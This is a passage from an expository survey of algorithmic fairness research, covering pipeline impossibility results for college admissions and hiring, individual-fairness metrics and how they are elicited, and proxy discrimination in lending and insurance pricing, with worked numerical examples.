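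Kannan and colleagues conjecture that the college cannot achieve pipeline equal opportunity by itself, even for a single known employer. They prove this for groups with equal variances, except when grades are exactly as noisy as the exam (γ² = 1). In that case, pipeline equal opportunity requires each group's exam cutoff to equal the grade that the employer demands from the other group.

The last row of the table meets this condition, so the conjecture is false in the one case that the proof left open. A student from group 0 must score at least −0.11 in the exam and 2.16 in grades, and for group 1 these thresholds are swapped. Because the two measurements are equally noisy, students of the same type have the same chance of meeting both thresholds. The college strongly favours group 0, the employer strongly favours group 1, and the two biases cancel exactly. This fairness is fragile, because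 if the employer's cost were 1.5 instead of 1.2, a student of type 1.5 would have a 9% chance in group 0 and a 20% chance in group 1.

Kannan and colleagues suggest looking for policies that meet their goals approximately, and the table contains a promising one. If the college admits 24% of each group, the overall chances of students of the same type never differ by more than six percentage points, compared with 25 points at type 1.5 under the common cutoff. But the employer is far from group-blind, since it requires 1.67 more grade points from group 0.

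### Many employers and informative grades

Most graduates can apply to many employers with different hiring costs, and Kannan and colleagues regard this as the main case. They prove that if the college reports informative grades and hiring costs can take any value in some range, the college cannot achieve even one of the two goals. This holds for any policy, including those that use lotteries, under which a higher exam score never reduces a student's chance of admission. A policy that broke this condition would give some students a reason to do badly on purpose. The only exception is to admit nobody, which gives everyone the same chance of a job.

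The proof begins with the strong form of irrelevance. For employers to have the same beliefs about both groups, the college's admissions would have to cancel the difference between the groups' distributions at every type. In the example, students of type 3 are about 12 times as common in group 1 as in group 0, and students of type 5 are 90 times as common. The ratio keeps growing, so the college would have to favour group 0 by a factor that grows without limit. It cannot do this, because in both groups the chance of admission levels off at a positive value as type rises. The strong form is therefore impossible for any two different normal distributions.

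Admission cutoffs that lead one employer to demand the same grade from both groups may not do so for another. The cutoffs of 2.01 for group 0 and 0.34 for group 1 have this effect on an employer with a cost of 1.2. An employer with a cost of 1.5 would demand a grade of 1.82 from group 0 and 1.71 from group 1. One with a cost of 1 would demand 0.45 and 0.51, so it would be more lenient towards group 0. The employer's estimate of a student's type rises with the grade at a rate equal to the remaining variance in type divided by γ². Because the college selected more strictly from group 0, its students' types vary less, and a good grade raises the employer's estimate by less.

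If employers at every cost in a range are group-blind, their estimates for the two groups must be equal at every grade in some range. The estimates must then also rise with the grade at the same rate, so the remaining variances are equal. Repeating the argument shows that all the higher moments, which describe the rest of a distribution's shape, are equal too. The employers' beliefs about the two groups are therefore identical, which is the strong form that the first step ruled out.

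For pipeline equal opportunity, a student's overall chance is the chance of admission multiplied by the chance of a high enough grade. Suppose that at some cost the employer sets different grade thresholds for the two groups. If the cost rises slightly, both thresholds rise and some students narrowly miss them. As student ability increases, the number who narrowly miss the lower threshold shrinks toward zero relative to the number who narrowly miss the higher one. Differences in admission would have to offset this to keep overall chances equal as the cost changes, but again they can offset only so much. The thresholds must therefore be equal at every cost. Every employer would then be group-blind, which is impossible by the previous argument.

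### What the model assumes

In this model, education does not change a student's type. The college only selects and certifies students, which is one long-standing view in economics of what a degree does. A college that taught disadvantaged students more than others could bring the groups' type distributions closer together, and the impossibility would disappear if they became identical. The model also treats type as a single fixed number, though Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that employers value many changing talents. Its students don't respond to incentives, whereas students in older economic models decide how much to invest in themselves.

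In the model, employers care only about expected type. An employer that also valued a diverse workforce might hire applicants from group 0 with lower grades than the model predicts.

The definition of fairness also does not correct for past inequity. If group 0 has a lower average because its schools were worse, pipeline equal opportunity still allows its members to get fewer jobs, as long as students who leave school with the same ability have the same chance of getting one. Kannan and colleagues note that someone might reasonably want a historically disadvantaged group to have a better chance at each level of ability, but they do not study that goal. Neither of the goals they study requires any particular number of people from each group to get jobs, so a college could satisfy both while admitting almost nobody from group 0.

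Finally, the model assumes that exams and grades are unbiased. Suppose the exam understates the ability of everyone in group 0 by one point, while grades remain accurate. With a common cutoff of 1, students from group 0 in effect face a cutoff of 2. Those who pass have an average type of 1.32 instead of 0.92, and an employer who knows about the bias will rate them more highly. If the exam understated their ability by more than about 1.57 points, an employer who saw no grades would prefer group 0's graduates to group 1's. Kannan and colleagues cite field evidence of such effects. Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg (2019) found in *The Dynamics of Discrimination* that users of a large online platform discriminated against women who had no track record but favoured women over men after a series of positive evaluations.

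A college that knows about the bias can correct it. In the version without grades, cutoffs of 0.72 for group 0 and 1.72 for group 1 would meet both goals for an employer with a cost of 1.2. These cutoffs hold students of the same type to the same standard, although they look like ordinary affirmative action. Correcting the bias does not make both goals achievable when grades are informative and there are many employers, because a constant exam bias that employers know about has the same effect as a higher cutoff for one group, and the impossibility proofs cover every pair of cutoffs.

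Unequal noise in test scores is harder to correct than bias. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2020) studies a college that knows each applicant's group and the bias and noise in that group's scores. The college can fully correct for an average bias. But if one group's scores are noisier, the college's estimates of ability for that group stay closer to the average, and fewer of the group's strong students stand out. If ability has mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups, and the error in exam scores has variance 1 in the first group and 3 in the second, a college that admits everyone with an estimated ability of at least 1 would take 7.9% of the first group and 2.3% of the second. Affirmative action could equalise these rates, but it would not help the college identify the strong students in the second group.

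### What a test of admissions alone would miss

A policy can fail a disparity-based test of the admission decision but pass tests of the whole pipeline, or the reverse. The policy without grades in the table meets both pipeline goals, but it admits group 0 at 37% of the rate for group 1, far below the four-fifths threshold. Admitting 24% of each group satisfies statistical parity, but the employer then requires a much higher grade from group 0 than from group 1.

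Equal true positive rates come closer to pipeline equal opportunity, because both concern people with ability. Suppose an auditor could count every student whose type is at least 1.2 as one who would succeed. With a common cutoff of 1 and reported grades, the college admits 74% of these students in group 0 and 79% in group 1. The gap arises only because these students are, on average, further above 1.2 in group 1. An auditor might reasonably overlook such a small gap, even though a student of type 1.5 is nearly twice as likely to get a job in group 1 as in group 0.

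Disparity-based tests conflict with one another, but a decision-maker can still satisfy any one of them by giving up others. By contrast, Kannan and colleagues show that a college cannot fully achieve even one of the goals they consider when grades are informative and there is a range of employers.

Group-blind hiring is also easier for an outsider to check than pipeline equal opportunity. An auditor with an employer's records could look for it by comparing the grades at which graduates from each group receive offers. Checking pipeline equal opportunity would require knowing the type of every applicant to the college, including rejected applicants, who never receive a grade.

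## Who decides which people are alike

Individual fairness depends on a similarity metric that somebody has to choose, and that choice largely determines what the requirement means in practice. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) remark in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* that the original definition in a way leaves the question of which decisions are fair to whoever finds the similarity function.

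### The case against the metric

Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, compares two universities. One trains an admissions system on its past decisions, which favoured white applicants. That preference predicts success well because racism on campus and in the job market holds black students back. The other adds points to black applicants' SAT scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to coaching. Each university can define a similarity metric under which its system is individually fair. Anyone choosing between the two metrics must already have decided when it is fair to take race into account, so Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot serve as a definition of fairness.

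In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) traces individual fairness to Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Some philosophers call the maxim empty because it doesn't specify what makes cases alike. Binns also doubts that individual fairness treats people as individuals. Two applicants with the same recorded features get the same chance, even if they differ in other ways, so the rule still generalises about a small group.

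Fleisher also argues that for some tasks no suitable metric exists. Suppose an admissions committee cannot choose between two applicants with the same grades and SAT scores: Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes the SAT and gains 20 points. The committee prefers her new application to her old one, but still cannot choose between her and Bridget. If being unable to choose means that two applicants are equally far from an ideal student, Claire's old and new applications must both be as far from the ideal as Bridget's. But the new one must also be closer than the old one, and no metric can satisfy both conditions.

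If the committee assigns a distance of zero to every pair it cannot rank, as a precaution, the extra 20 points cannot help Claire. Her old application must get the same chance as Bridget's, and Bridget's must get the same chance as Claire's new one. This holds even if the committee does not consider two people equal just because it cannot rank them.

The best reply to the charge of circularity is that other tests also contain moral judgements, and a metric makes them explicit. Fleisher accepts that a metric could usefully combine judgements people have already made. Binns imagines an admissions panel which believes that disadvantage lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. The panel could require equal selection rates, but outsiders would not learn what it believed. If it instead used a metric that treated a score of 1500 in that group like 1600 in the other, a critic who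 thought the right figure was 50 points could see the panel's figure and dispute it.

Even a public metric can be hard to interpret. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that people can manipulate individual fairness when a system predicts scores, and argues that it is a very weak requirement for some choices of features and metric.

Individual fairness makes violations easy to demonstrate. Ben-David and colleagues point out that two people and their treatment are enough, whereas a violation of a group test cannot be traced to particular people. For example, a rejected applicant can point to a friend who was admitted with lower grades. But the original definition only establishes that the two were treated too differently. Identifying who was wronged also requires a ranking of the outcomes.

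### Asking one person who is closer to whom

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, assumes that a fair-minded arbiter can recognise similarity between people without being able to describe it. The arbiter answers easy questions, such as whether person a is more similar to b or to c, and a smaller number of hard questions about the exact distance between two people on a scale from 0 to 1.

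The method works because a metric can safely understate distances. If two people are really 0.3 apart and the metric puts them 0.2 apart, any rule that respects the metric also respects the true distance. Ilvento gets a safe understatement by choosing one person r as a reference point and using

d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

The difference between x's and y's distances from r never exceeds the true distance between x and y, because going from r to x by way of y is never shorter than going directly, and the same holds with x and y swapped. The arbiter's easy answers are enough to sort everyone by distance from r. The algorithm then queries the arbiter for the exact distances from r to the first and last people in the list. If these differ by more than a tolerance α, it cuts the list in half and repeats the step on each half. Otherwise, it assigns everyone in that part of the list the same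 distance from r. The finished metric never overstates a distance by more than α.

For 1,000 people, sorting takes at most about 9,000 comparisons. With α at 0.1, the arbiter has to supply exact distances for at most about 120 of the 499,500 pairs.

Understating distances is safe for applicants but reduces the decision-maker's gain. The lender's three applicants, a, b and c, lie at 0, 0.1 and 0.4 on a line. With a as the reference person, the method recovers every distance. With b as the reference, it puts a and c only 0.2 apart instead of 0.4. The most profitable chances the lender can fairly give the three applicants then fall from 0.4, 0.3 and 0 to 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and its gain falls from 0.34 to 0.18.

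Ilvento therefore uses several reference people and takes the largest distance that any of them gives. If everyone in some part of the population is within γ of a reference person, the method understates distances involving those people by at most 2γ. Extending the metric to people outside the sample also requires assuming that a computer can learn from examples whether someone is within a given distance of a reference person.

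The main results assume that there is one arbiter, or several who always agree, and that the answers are consistent and never change. A relaxed version allows limited errors in the exact distances and lets the arbiter say that a comparison is too close to call. Neither version deals with prejudice that arbiters don't know they have. As Fleisher notes, combining many people's answers removes random error but leaves any bias they share.

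People find it especially hard to compare individuals from very different groups. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) suggests that judges rank people only within their own group, and that the designer then link people who hold the same relative position in different groups. This settles every comparison between groups in advance by assuming that the groups are equally deserving. A lender that must treat the top tenth of blue applicants like the top tenth of green applicants, and so on down the ranking, will select both groups at the same rate, which is statistical parity.

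### Asking many people which pairs to treat alike

Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, use people's judgments about pairs of individuals instead of a metric. For each pair, A and B, people choose one of four answers: treat them the same, treat A at least as well as B, treat B at least as well as A, or no constraint. The answers don't have to be consistent with one another.

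An algorithm then looks for the most accurate rule that satisfies the judges' answers, with two allowances. The chances of a constrained pair may differ by up to γ in the wrong direction without counting as a violation. The average excess over γ, weighted by the share of judges who wanted each constraint, may be at most η. The algorithm finds the rule by simulating a game in which one player proposes rules and the other raises the penalty on the constraints those rules break. Jung and colleagues prove that with large enough random samples of people and pairs, the average violation in the sample will be close to that in the population.

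Their questions concern only how people fare relative to each other. They recall the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who reportedly said that police at a campus protest treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else. Fleisher disagrees with this way of separating injustice from unfairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, but Fleisher thinks a capable student could rightly call the rejection unfair.

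Jung and colleagues tested a simpler version of the method with 43 undergraduates and 5,829 records from the COMPAS data. Each student saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether the two should get the same prediction. The records gave each defendant's age, sex, race, charge and criminal history, but not whether that person had reoffended. The students' answers produced 1,432 constraints, an average of 33 per student.

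The model lost much more accuracy satisfying some students' answers than others'. It was wrong about 32% of the time without constraints and 50% of the time under the most demanding ones. With γ at 0.3, the error rate correlated with the number of pairs a student constrained, at about 0.69. But even among students who constrained about 16 pairs, error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points. When Jung and colleagues pooled all the answers, they could reach the lowest error while violating the average constraint by about 25%. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty.

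The study is weak evidence about whether people agree. Jung and colleagues do not report how often two students gave the same answer about the same pair. If they drew each student's pairs separately from the 17 million possible pairs, almost no pair was judged by more than one student. Some of the variation between students may therefore reflect which defendants each one saw. The students were also not people affected by COMPAS.

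### Waiting for someone to object

A decision-maker can let an auditor object to its decisions as it makes them, instead of asking questions in advance. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) describes a 2018 framework in which the auditor had to report every pair of similar people who received very different assessments. The decision-maker didn't know the auditor's similarity metric, but the framework assumed it was a Mahalanobis distance, which is a straight-line distance calculated after weighting the features and their combinations.

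*Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning* (2020) requires less feedback from the auditor, who reports only one violating pair per round. In each round, k people arrive and the learner applies its current rule. Its loss is the number of mistakes plus a penalty, which is a constant C times the amount by which the reported pair's violation exceeds a tolerance α. The auditor reports a pair only if its violation exceeds α by at least ε, so each report adds at least C × ε to the loss.

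With ten people per round and ε at 0.05, setting C to 220 makes the penalty for each reported violation at least 11. Violating fairness can prevent at most ten mistakes, so the learner's loss in that round is at least 1 higher than a fair rule's. Online-learning algorithms can ensure that the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed fair rule by an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The share of rounds with a violation then shrinks towards zero. This argument can fail if the learner is much more accurate than the fair rule in the other rounds, because those gains offset the penalties. It works best when some fair rule is also accurate.

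*Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) applies this kind of auditing to settings such as lending, where a bank only learns whether applicants repay if it approves them. It also allows for panels of auditors, each using their own judgement. The distances an auditor assigns between people must be symmetric and nonnegative, but they need not form a metric. In all these versions, the algorithm learns the auditor's standards by violating them, so early applicants bear most of the unfairness.

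### From a sample to everyone else

Rothblum and Yona assume that the metric is fully known. Their guarantee gives the number of people a learner must examine for fairness in the sample to carry over to people outside it, with a small share of exceptions. They divide the sample into pairs so that each person appears only once, because pairs that share a person would not be independent. The required sample size is proportional to 1/(ε₁²ε₂²), where ε₁ is the allowed increase in the share of unfairly treated pairs and ε₂ is the allowed increase in the margin. Halving either one requires four times as many people.

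This pairing would also limit how many distances an arbiter has to judge. A sample of 1,000 people forms 500 separate pairs, so checking a rule takes 500 judgements. The guarantee also protects large groups, even if nobody lists them beforehand.

Other researchers estimate the metric from data. *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data* (2020) presents two methods, FACE and EXPLORE. The general idea is to collect examples that people consider alike despite belonging to different groups, find the directions in which their features differ, and ignore those directions when measuring distance.

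Suppose judges consider a mother who scored 70 on a test after 12 months out of work equivalent to a father who scored 75 with no break. A metric that ignores the difference between them compares people only by their score plus 5/12 of a point for each month out of work, which is 75 for both. But the metric gives everyone the same credit, so a man who spent five years out of work for any reason gains 25 points. The method assumes that the judges chose suitable examples and that differences along the ignored direction are irrelevant to the job.

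Recent work on graphs starts with even less information. In a graph of users on a website, for example, experts may have judged only a few pairs. Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues (2025), in *FairExpand*, train a model with a penalty for representing similar users differently, which they calculate as the sum over known pairs of

similarity × (distance between the two users' representations)²

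A second model then predicts which other pairs are similar. The algorithm adds the most probable pairs, plus some random ones to reach users for whom it has no information, and repeats the process. In tests on six real-world graphs, this made the models fairer while keeping their accuracy high. Because the penalty is a sum, a low total does not guarantee fair treatment for any particular pair. Salganik and colleagues make no assumption about where the similarities come from, so somebody still has to make the first judgements.

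### Fair decisions that combine into an unfair whole

Decisions that are each fair can be unfair in combination, even with a perfect metric for every task. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes two advertisers, one for jobs and one for household goods, competing for one space on a web page. Suppose two people are equally qualified for the job, but one is a new parent and much more likely to buy household goods. The household goods advertiser pays more, so its advertisement appears whenever it bids. It bids more often for the new parent, who therefore sees the job advertisement less often.

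| | New parent | Other person |
|---|---|---|
| Household goods advertiser bids | 70% | 10% |
| Job advertiser bids | 80% | 80% |
| Sees the job advertisement | 24% | 72% |
| Sees it if the website first picks an advertiser by coin toss | 40% | 40% |

Each advertiser is fair by the metric for its own task, so an auditor who examined each one separately would find nothing wrong. The job advertiser treats the two people identically, but one of them is three times as likely to see its advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks with non-trivial metrics, and any way of choosing between competing bids, some pair of individually fair classifiers is unfair when combined.

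The last row shows their remedy, in which the website chooses the advertiser before looking at the person. This restores fairness without requiring advertisers to cooperate, but it leaves more spaces empty. The new parent sees no advertisement 25% of the time instead of 6%, and the other person sees none 55% of the time instead of 18%.

Repeating a fair decision can also widen a small gap between people's chances. Suppose two students are 0.1 apart, and every college admits one with a 20% chance and the other with a 10% chance. If both apply to five colleges, their chances of getting into at least one are 67% and 41%, a gap of 0.26. With many more applications, the gap shrinks again because both students almost certainly get in somewhere. Dwork and Ilvento show that the problem doesn't arise if every student already has at least a 50% chance of getting in somewhere and at least a 50% chance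 at each additional college.

Fairness is also harder to achieve when an employer must hire a fixed number of people. If it considers candidates in the order they apply and stops when the places are full, those with friends at the company may have an advantage because they hear about the job first. The employer can avoid this by considering candidates in random order, provided it knows who they all are. But a quota can make fairness impossible. Suppose the employer must hire 20 of 60 candidates, half of those hired must come from a group of 10, and each member of this group has five exact equals among the other 50 candidates. Everyone in the small group gets a job, while the others have an average chance of 20%.

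Group tests have problems too. If the job advertiser notices that too few women see its advertisement, it may bid more for women in general. It will then reach more women without children, while the household goods advertiser still outbids it for mothers. The numbers for men and women can become equal without helping the mothers who were missing out. The job advertiser may not be allowed to know who is a parent.

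### Changing only the name

Testers often check a language model for discrimination by giving it the same CV or loan application twice, changing only the applicant's name or stated group, and comparing its answers. They in effect set the distance between the two versions to zero and check whether the model gives both equal chances. A reliable gap is evidence of discrimination from just two cases, as Ben-David and colleagues require, and shows which applicant did worse.

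Changing only the gender on a CV and comparing the model's scores is a much narrower test than individual fairness, because it compares only people who are identical in every other respect. If a model marks down any CV that mentions a women's chess club, both versions of the CV lose the same amount and the test doesn't detect the discrimination. The test also never compares two people who are equally good in different ways, which would require someone to judge which different people are alike.

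The test can also fail a model that individual fairness would allow. Fleisher discusses a related method that requires a system to give the same result regardless of a person's protected attributes, and objects that this requirement rules out corrections for disadvantage. A model that added points to black applicants' SAT scores to adjust for unequal coaching would fail a paired test, even if it followed the university's chosen metric exactly.

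Averaging over many such pairs compares groups and can hide unfairness. If a model favours women's names by ten percentage points for nursing jobs and men's names by ten points for engineering jobs, the average gap across equal numbers of each is zero, although the model treats the two names in every pair unequally. Testing a single pair requires many repetitions, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. With 100 answers to each version, approval rates of 62% and 58% are weak evidence of unequal treatment, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

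## What counts as a proxy, and whether proxies can be found in large models

Changing the name on a CV tests only one clue to an applicant's race or sex. Postcode, school and first language can also be clues, and people who agree that proxy discrimination is wrong often disagree about which of these count as proxies. Tschantz (2022), in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, compares the definitions in use and finds that they use different criteria. Calling postcode a proxy for race may mean only that the two are associated, but accusing a credit model of using it as a proxy is a claim about how the model works, and perhaps about why it works that way.

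### One postcode, three kinds of definition

The simplest definitions count anything statistically associated with race as a proxy for it. Causal definitions also require the proxy to affect the decision. Definitions based on intention require the lender to have chosen the postcode as a way of reaching people of a particular race. The table applies all three to lenders that treat postcodes differently. It has two columns for causal effect because an auditor can either change only the postcode on the form or imagine the applicant actually living elsewhere.

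| What the lender does | Dependence | Effect of changing the form | Effect of moving the applicant | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses an area because its residents are black | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy |
| Refuses a mostly black area because its houses flood | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy | No |
| Adds 10 points for a mostly white area, and deducts 10 for the higher rents there | Proxy | Proxy | No | No |
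| Ignores postcodes but counts local house prices, which are higher in white areas | Proxy | No | Proxy | No |
| Refuses an area that it wrongly believes to be mostly black | No | No | No | Proxy |

The two causal tests disagree about rents and house prices. In the rent example, an applicant gains or loses 10 points if an auditor changes only the postcode, but an applicant who really moved would also pay a different rent, and the two effects would cancel. In the house price example, the lender never looks at the postcode, so changing it on the form would not affect the score, but moving house would. Datta and colleagues change one step of the program and hold the rest fixed, so they would not treat the postcode as a proxy in the house price example, but they would examine house prices themselves as a possible proxy.

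The last row is a hard case for any definition based on real associations, since the lender wants to exclude black applicants and fails only because it is misinformed. Tschantz notes that defining proxies by what people believe would catch this lender, but would also let bigots create proxies just by believing in them. Most of the writers in the survey think intention makes proxy discrimination worse but is not required for it.

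Defining a proxy as any feature statistically dependent on a protected attribute is too broad. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele is associated with race, but it seems odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell anaemia. Associations also change with the population. A feature might be unrelated to race across the world, closely related to it in the United States, unrelated in Georgia and closely related again in Atlanta. Features can also be more informative in combination. We can predict whether someone is an immigrant from the language they speak at home much better if we also know which country they live in.

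Tschantz concludes that no definition of a proxy is the correct one, and that a precise definition will either be artificially narrow or rule out almost all classification. That is a good reason not to expect a single test for proxies. But a lender still has to decide whether to keep the postcode in its model, and it can base that decision on some of the narrower definitions.

### Proxies and resolving variables

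In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) start with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Someone then labels some of the variables influenced by a protected attribute, such as race or sex, as proxies or resolving variables. In this framework, a proxy is a variable that should not affect the decision, and a resolving variable is one through which the protected attribute may acceptably affect it.

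Their example of a resolving variable is choice of department in Berkeley admissions. Women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments, but within departments they did slightly better. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap is not evidence of discrimination. Someone who thought that women had been steered towards those departments could refuse to treat it as one.

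What happens to the unlabelled variables depends on where the burden of proof lies. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptic, who objects to every causal path from race to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, and a "benevolent" observer, who accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. The benevolent observer's condition is that a score R has the same distribution whatever value the proxy P is set to:

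Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

Here do(P = p) means giving everyone the value p, which is different from observing the people who already have it.

Suppose that A is 1 for white applicants and 0 for black ones, that P is 1 for an address in a favoured area and 0 elsewhere, and that an applicant's savings, in thousands of dollars, are

X = 20A + 10P + random variation

The 20 reflects inherited wealth, and the 10 reflects what an address in the favoured area adds through rising house prices. A lender that scores people by their savings never sees the postcode, but moving an applicant into the favoured area would still raise the score by 10. Deleting postcodes from the data would leave this effect in place. Kilbertus and colleagues instead propose giving the lender the postcode so that it can subtract the effect and use X − 10P.

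The lender cannot find the 10 by comparing average savings in the two areas, because their racial makeup also differs. If 80% of people in the favoured area are white and 20% in the other, average savings are 26 and 4. Only 10 of that 22-point gap comes from the address, and the other 12 comes from that difference in racial makeup. Subtracting 22 would therefore overcorrect. The lender needs to know that race affects savings directly as well as through the address, and to estimate each effect separately.

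Datta and colleagues' account requires the program, a sample of people and each person's protected attribute. Kilbertus and colleagues' causal account also requires a correct causal graph, which they acknowledge as a limitation, but the graph can settle cases that the data alone cannot. For example, Hardt and colleagues' two lending scenarios, one based on wealth and the other on profiling, produce identical records. Kilbertus and colleagues show that if the wealth score is a resolving variable, only the profiling score is discriminatory, and they prove that no test of the records alone could generally reveal this.

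After the correction, white applicants are still 20 points ahead on average. The benevolent observer accepts this gap, while the sceptic objects unless inherited wealth is a resolving variable. The graph shows where they disagree morally but does not settle the disagreement.

Tschantz also questions the requirement that a proxy be an effect of the protected attribute. An employer that wanted to avoid workers with expensive health problems could ask applicants to gather shopping trolleys. Willingness to do so and low health costs both result from good health, and neither causes the other, but willingness would still serve the employer's purpose well.

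### Features that predict only because they reveal the group

Both causal tests give the same result for the flooded area and the area refused for its residents' race, although many people would judge the two differently. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, whom Tschantz quotes at length, distinguish them by defining a practice as proxy discrimination only if it is useful to the decision-maker at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group.

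Suppose that 80% of white applicants and 60% of black applicants repay their loans wherever they live, perhaps because employers discriminate. In an area that is 80% white, 76% of applicants repay. In an area that is 20% white, 64% do. A model trained without data on race will learn to favour the first area, but the postcode is useful only because it reveals race, and it predicts nothing among applicants of the same race. In the flooded area, by contrast, people of either race have more trouble repaying than people of the same race elsewhere.

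Prince and Schwarcz say proxy discrimination can be intentional, when a lender deliberately picks a feature that reveals race, or unintentional, when an ordinary learning algorithm selects that feature because it improves accuracy. An auditor can look for the unintentional kind by training the model with and without race as an input. If the postcode's weight shrinks when race is included, the postcode was partly standing in for race.

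The comparison can mislead when two features are equally good predictors. Ridge regression, a common method that discourages large weights, gives two identical features a weight of 0.5 each, but gives one a weight of 1 if the other is missing. An auditor who started with either feature would conclude that it was a proxy for the other.

### A price that does not guess the customer's sex

Most postcodes probably predict repayment both in their own right and by revealing race, and a lender would like to use only the first kind of prediction. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for doing this in insurance, where European law forbids setting prices by sex.

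Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of a customer with permitted characteristics x and protected attribute d. An insurer that leaves d out of its data ends up charging

Σ μ(x, d) × Pr(d | x)

with the sum taken over the possible values of d. The weights Pr(d | x) are the chances that a customer with characteristics x belongs to each group, so the insurer is in effect guessing the customer's sex, even if nobody at the company knows it. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights for everybody:

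Σ μ(x, d) × Pr(d)

Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with an invented health insurer, 45% of whose business is with women. Sex is protected and smoking is not.

| | Claim rate, women | Claim rate, men | Share who are women | Price ignoring sex | Discrimination-free price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 85% | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 30% | 0.176 | 0.184 |

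Smokers claim more than non-smokers of the same sex, so they should pay more. But they pay an extra 0.053 under the price that ignores sex, and only 0.016 under the discrimination-free price. Most of the original difference arose because smokers were usually women, and women claimed more. In the lending example, with equal numbers of black and white applicants, the same formula predicts that 70% will repay in both areas, so the postcode no longer affects the prediction.

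The formula has some drawbacks. The insurer has to know its customers' sex to keep it from affecting prices. It also collects slightly too little, about 110.8 for every 112 of claims, though it can correct this by giving women a weight of 48.3% instead of 44.8%. And prices follow individual customers' claims less closely, because the insurer no longer uses information that helped predict those claims.

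*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* later described the formula as removing the causal effects of sensitive attributes, but the formula's inventors rely only on statistical association. They say it coincides with a causal effect under further assumptions that insurers can rarely check, such as having no unmeasured common causes.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) also describes an extension that does use a causal graph and separates the pathways by which a sensitive attribute affects the price.

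### Proxy discrimination without a gap, and a gap without proxy discrimination

A discrimination-free price can still differ between groups on average. *What is fair?* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical insurance product whose expected claims depend only on age. The women who buy it are 35 on average and the men 45. Charging by age makes men pay more on average, but the insurer gains nothing by guessing anyone's sex, so there is no proxy discrimination.

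They also prove that the reverse can happen. A simplified version of one of their examples has equal numbers of green and blue drivers. Half of all drivers have a car alarm, and most of those are blue. An alarm reduces expected claims by 50 for drivers of either colour, but blue drivers' expected claims are 100 higher.

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims, green drivers | 250 | 300 |
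| Expected claims, blue drivers | 350 | 400 |
| Share who are blue | 75% | 25% |
| Price ignoring colour | 325 | 325 |
| Discrimination-free price | 300 | 350 |

An insurer that ignores colour charges everybody 325, which satisfies statistical parity. But drivers with alarms lose the discount they deserve, because the insurer treats an alarm as a sign that the driver is blue. The discrimination-free price restores the discount, but blue drivers then pay 312.50 on average and green drivers 337.50. An insurer that wanted both equal averages and no proxy discrimination would have to stop basing prices on alarms.

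Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can miss some effects of discrimination. If detailed driving data predicts claims so well that knowing a driver's race adds nothing, the formula leaves prices unchanged. But people of one race may drive at night more often because discrimination has limited the jobs open to them, and charging for night driving then makes them pay more because of that discrimination. Lindholm and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers monitor gaps between groups, though they do not think insurers should have to eliminate them.

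Measuring how much proxy discrimination a price contains is also more informative than testing only whether it contains any. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) notes that Lindholm and colleagues have since developed such a measure, based on how much prices vary.

### Searching linear models

The formula corrects a price without identifying which features were acting as proxies. Datta and colleagues' algorithm does identify them, but it is slow when a linear model has many terms. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, found a much faster method for models of the form

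Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

They search for a component P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, in which each α lies between 0 and 1, so a component can include part of a term. A component's association is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its influence is its variance divided by the variance of the model's predictions.

These definitions let the search be treated as a geometry problem, in which each term is an arrow. An arrow's length shows how much the term varies, and the angle between two arrows shows how closely the terms are correlated. Components with a high enough association lie inside a cone around the arrow for race, and the algorithm looks for the longest one. Finding it exactly can be hard, so Yeom and colleagues also solve an easier problem that overestimates influence. If even the overestimate is below the threshold, the model has no proxy, but a result above the threshold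 may be a false positive.

Yeom and colleagues tried the method on two sets of policing data, and it took less than a second. The first came from the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. They did not have the model, so they trained a linear model to imitate it, using its eight inputs and records of about 290,000 people. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.02, the largest influence was 0.23. The largest influence fell to about 0.04 when the minimum association was raised to 0.04, and to zero at 0.07. Much of the association came from gang membership. When they treated that as a legitimate input, no remaining proxy had an association above 0.033.

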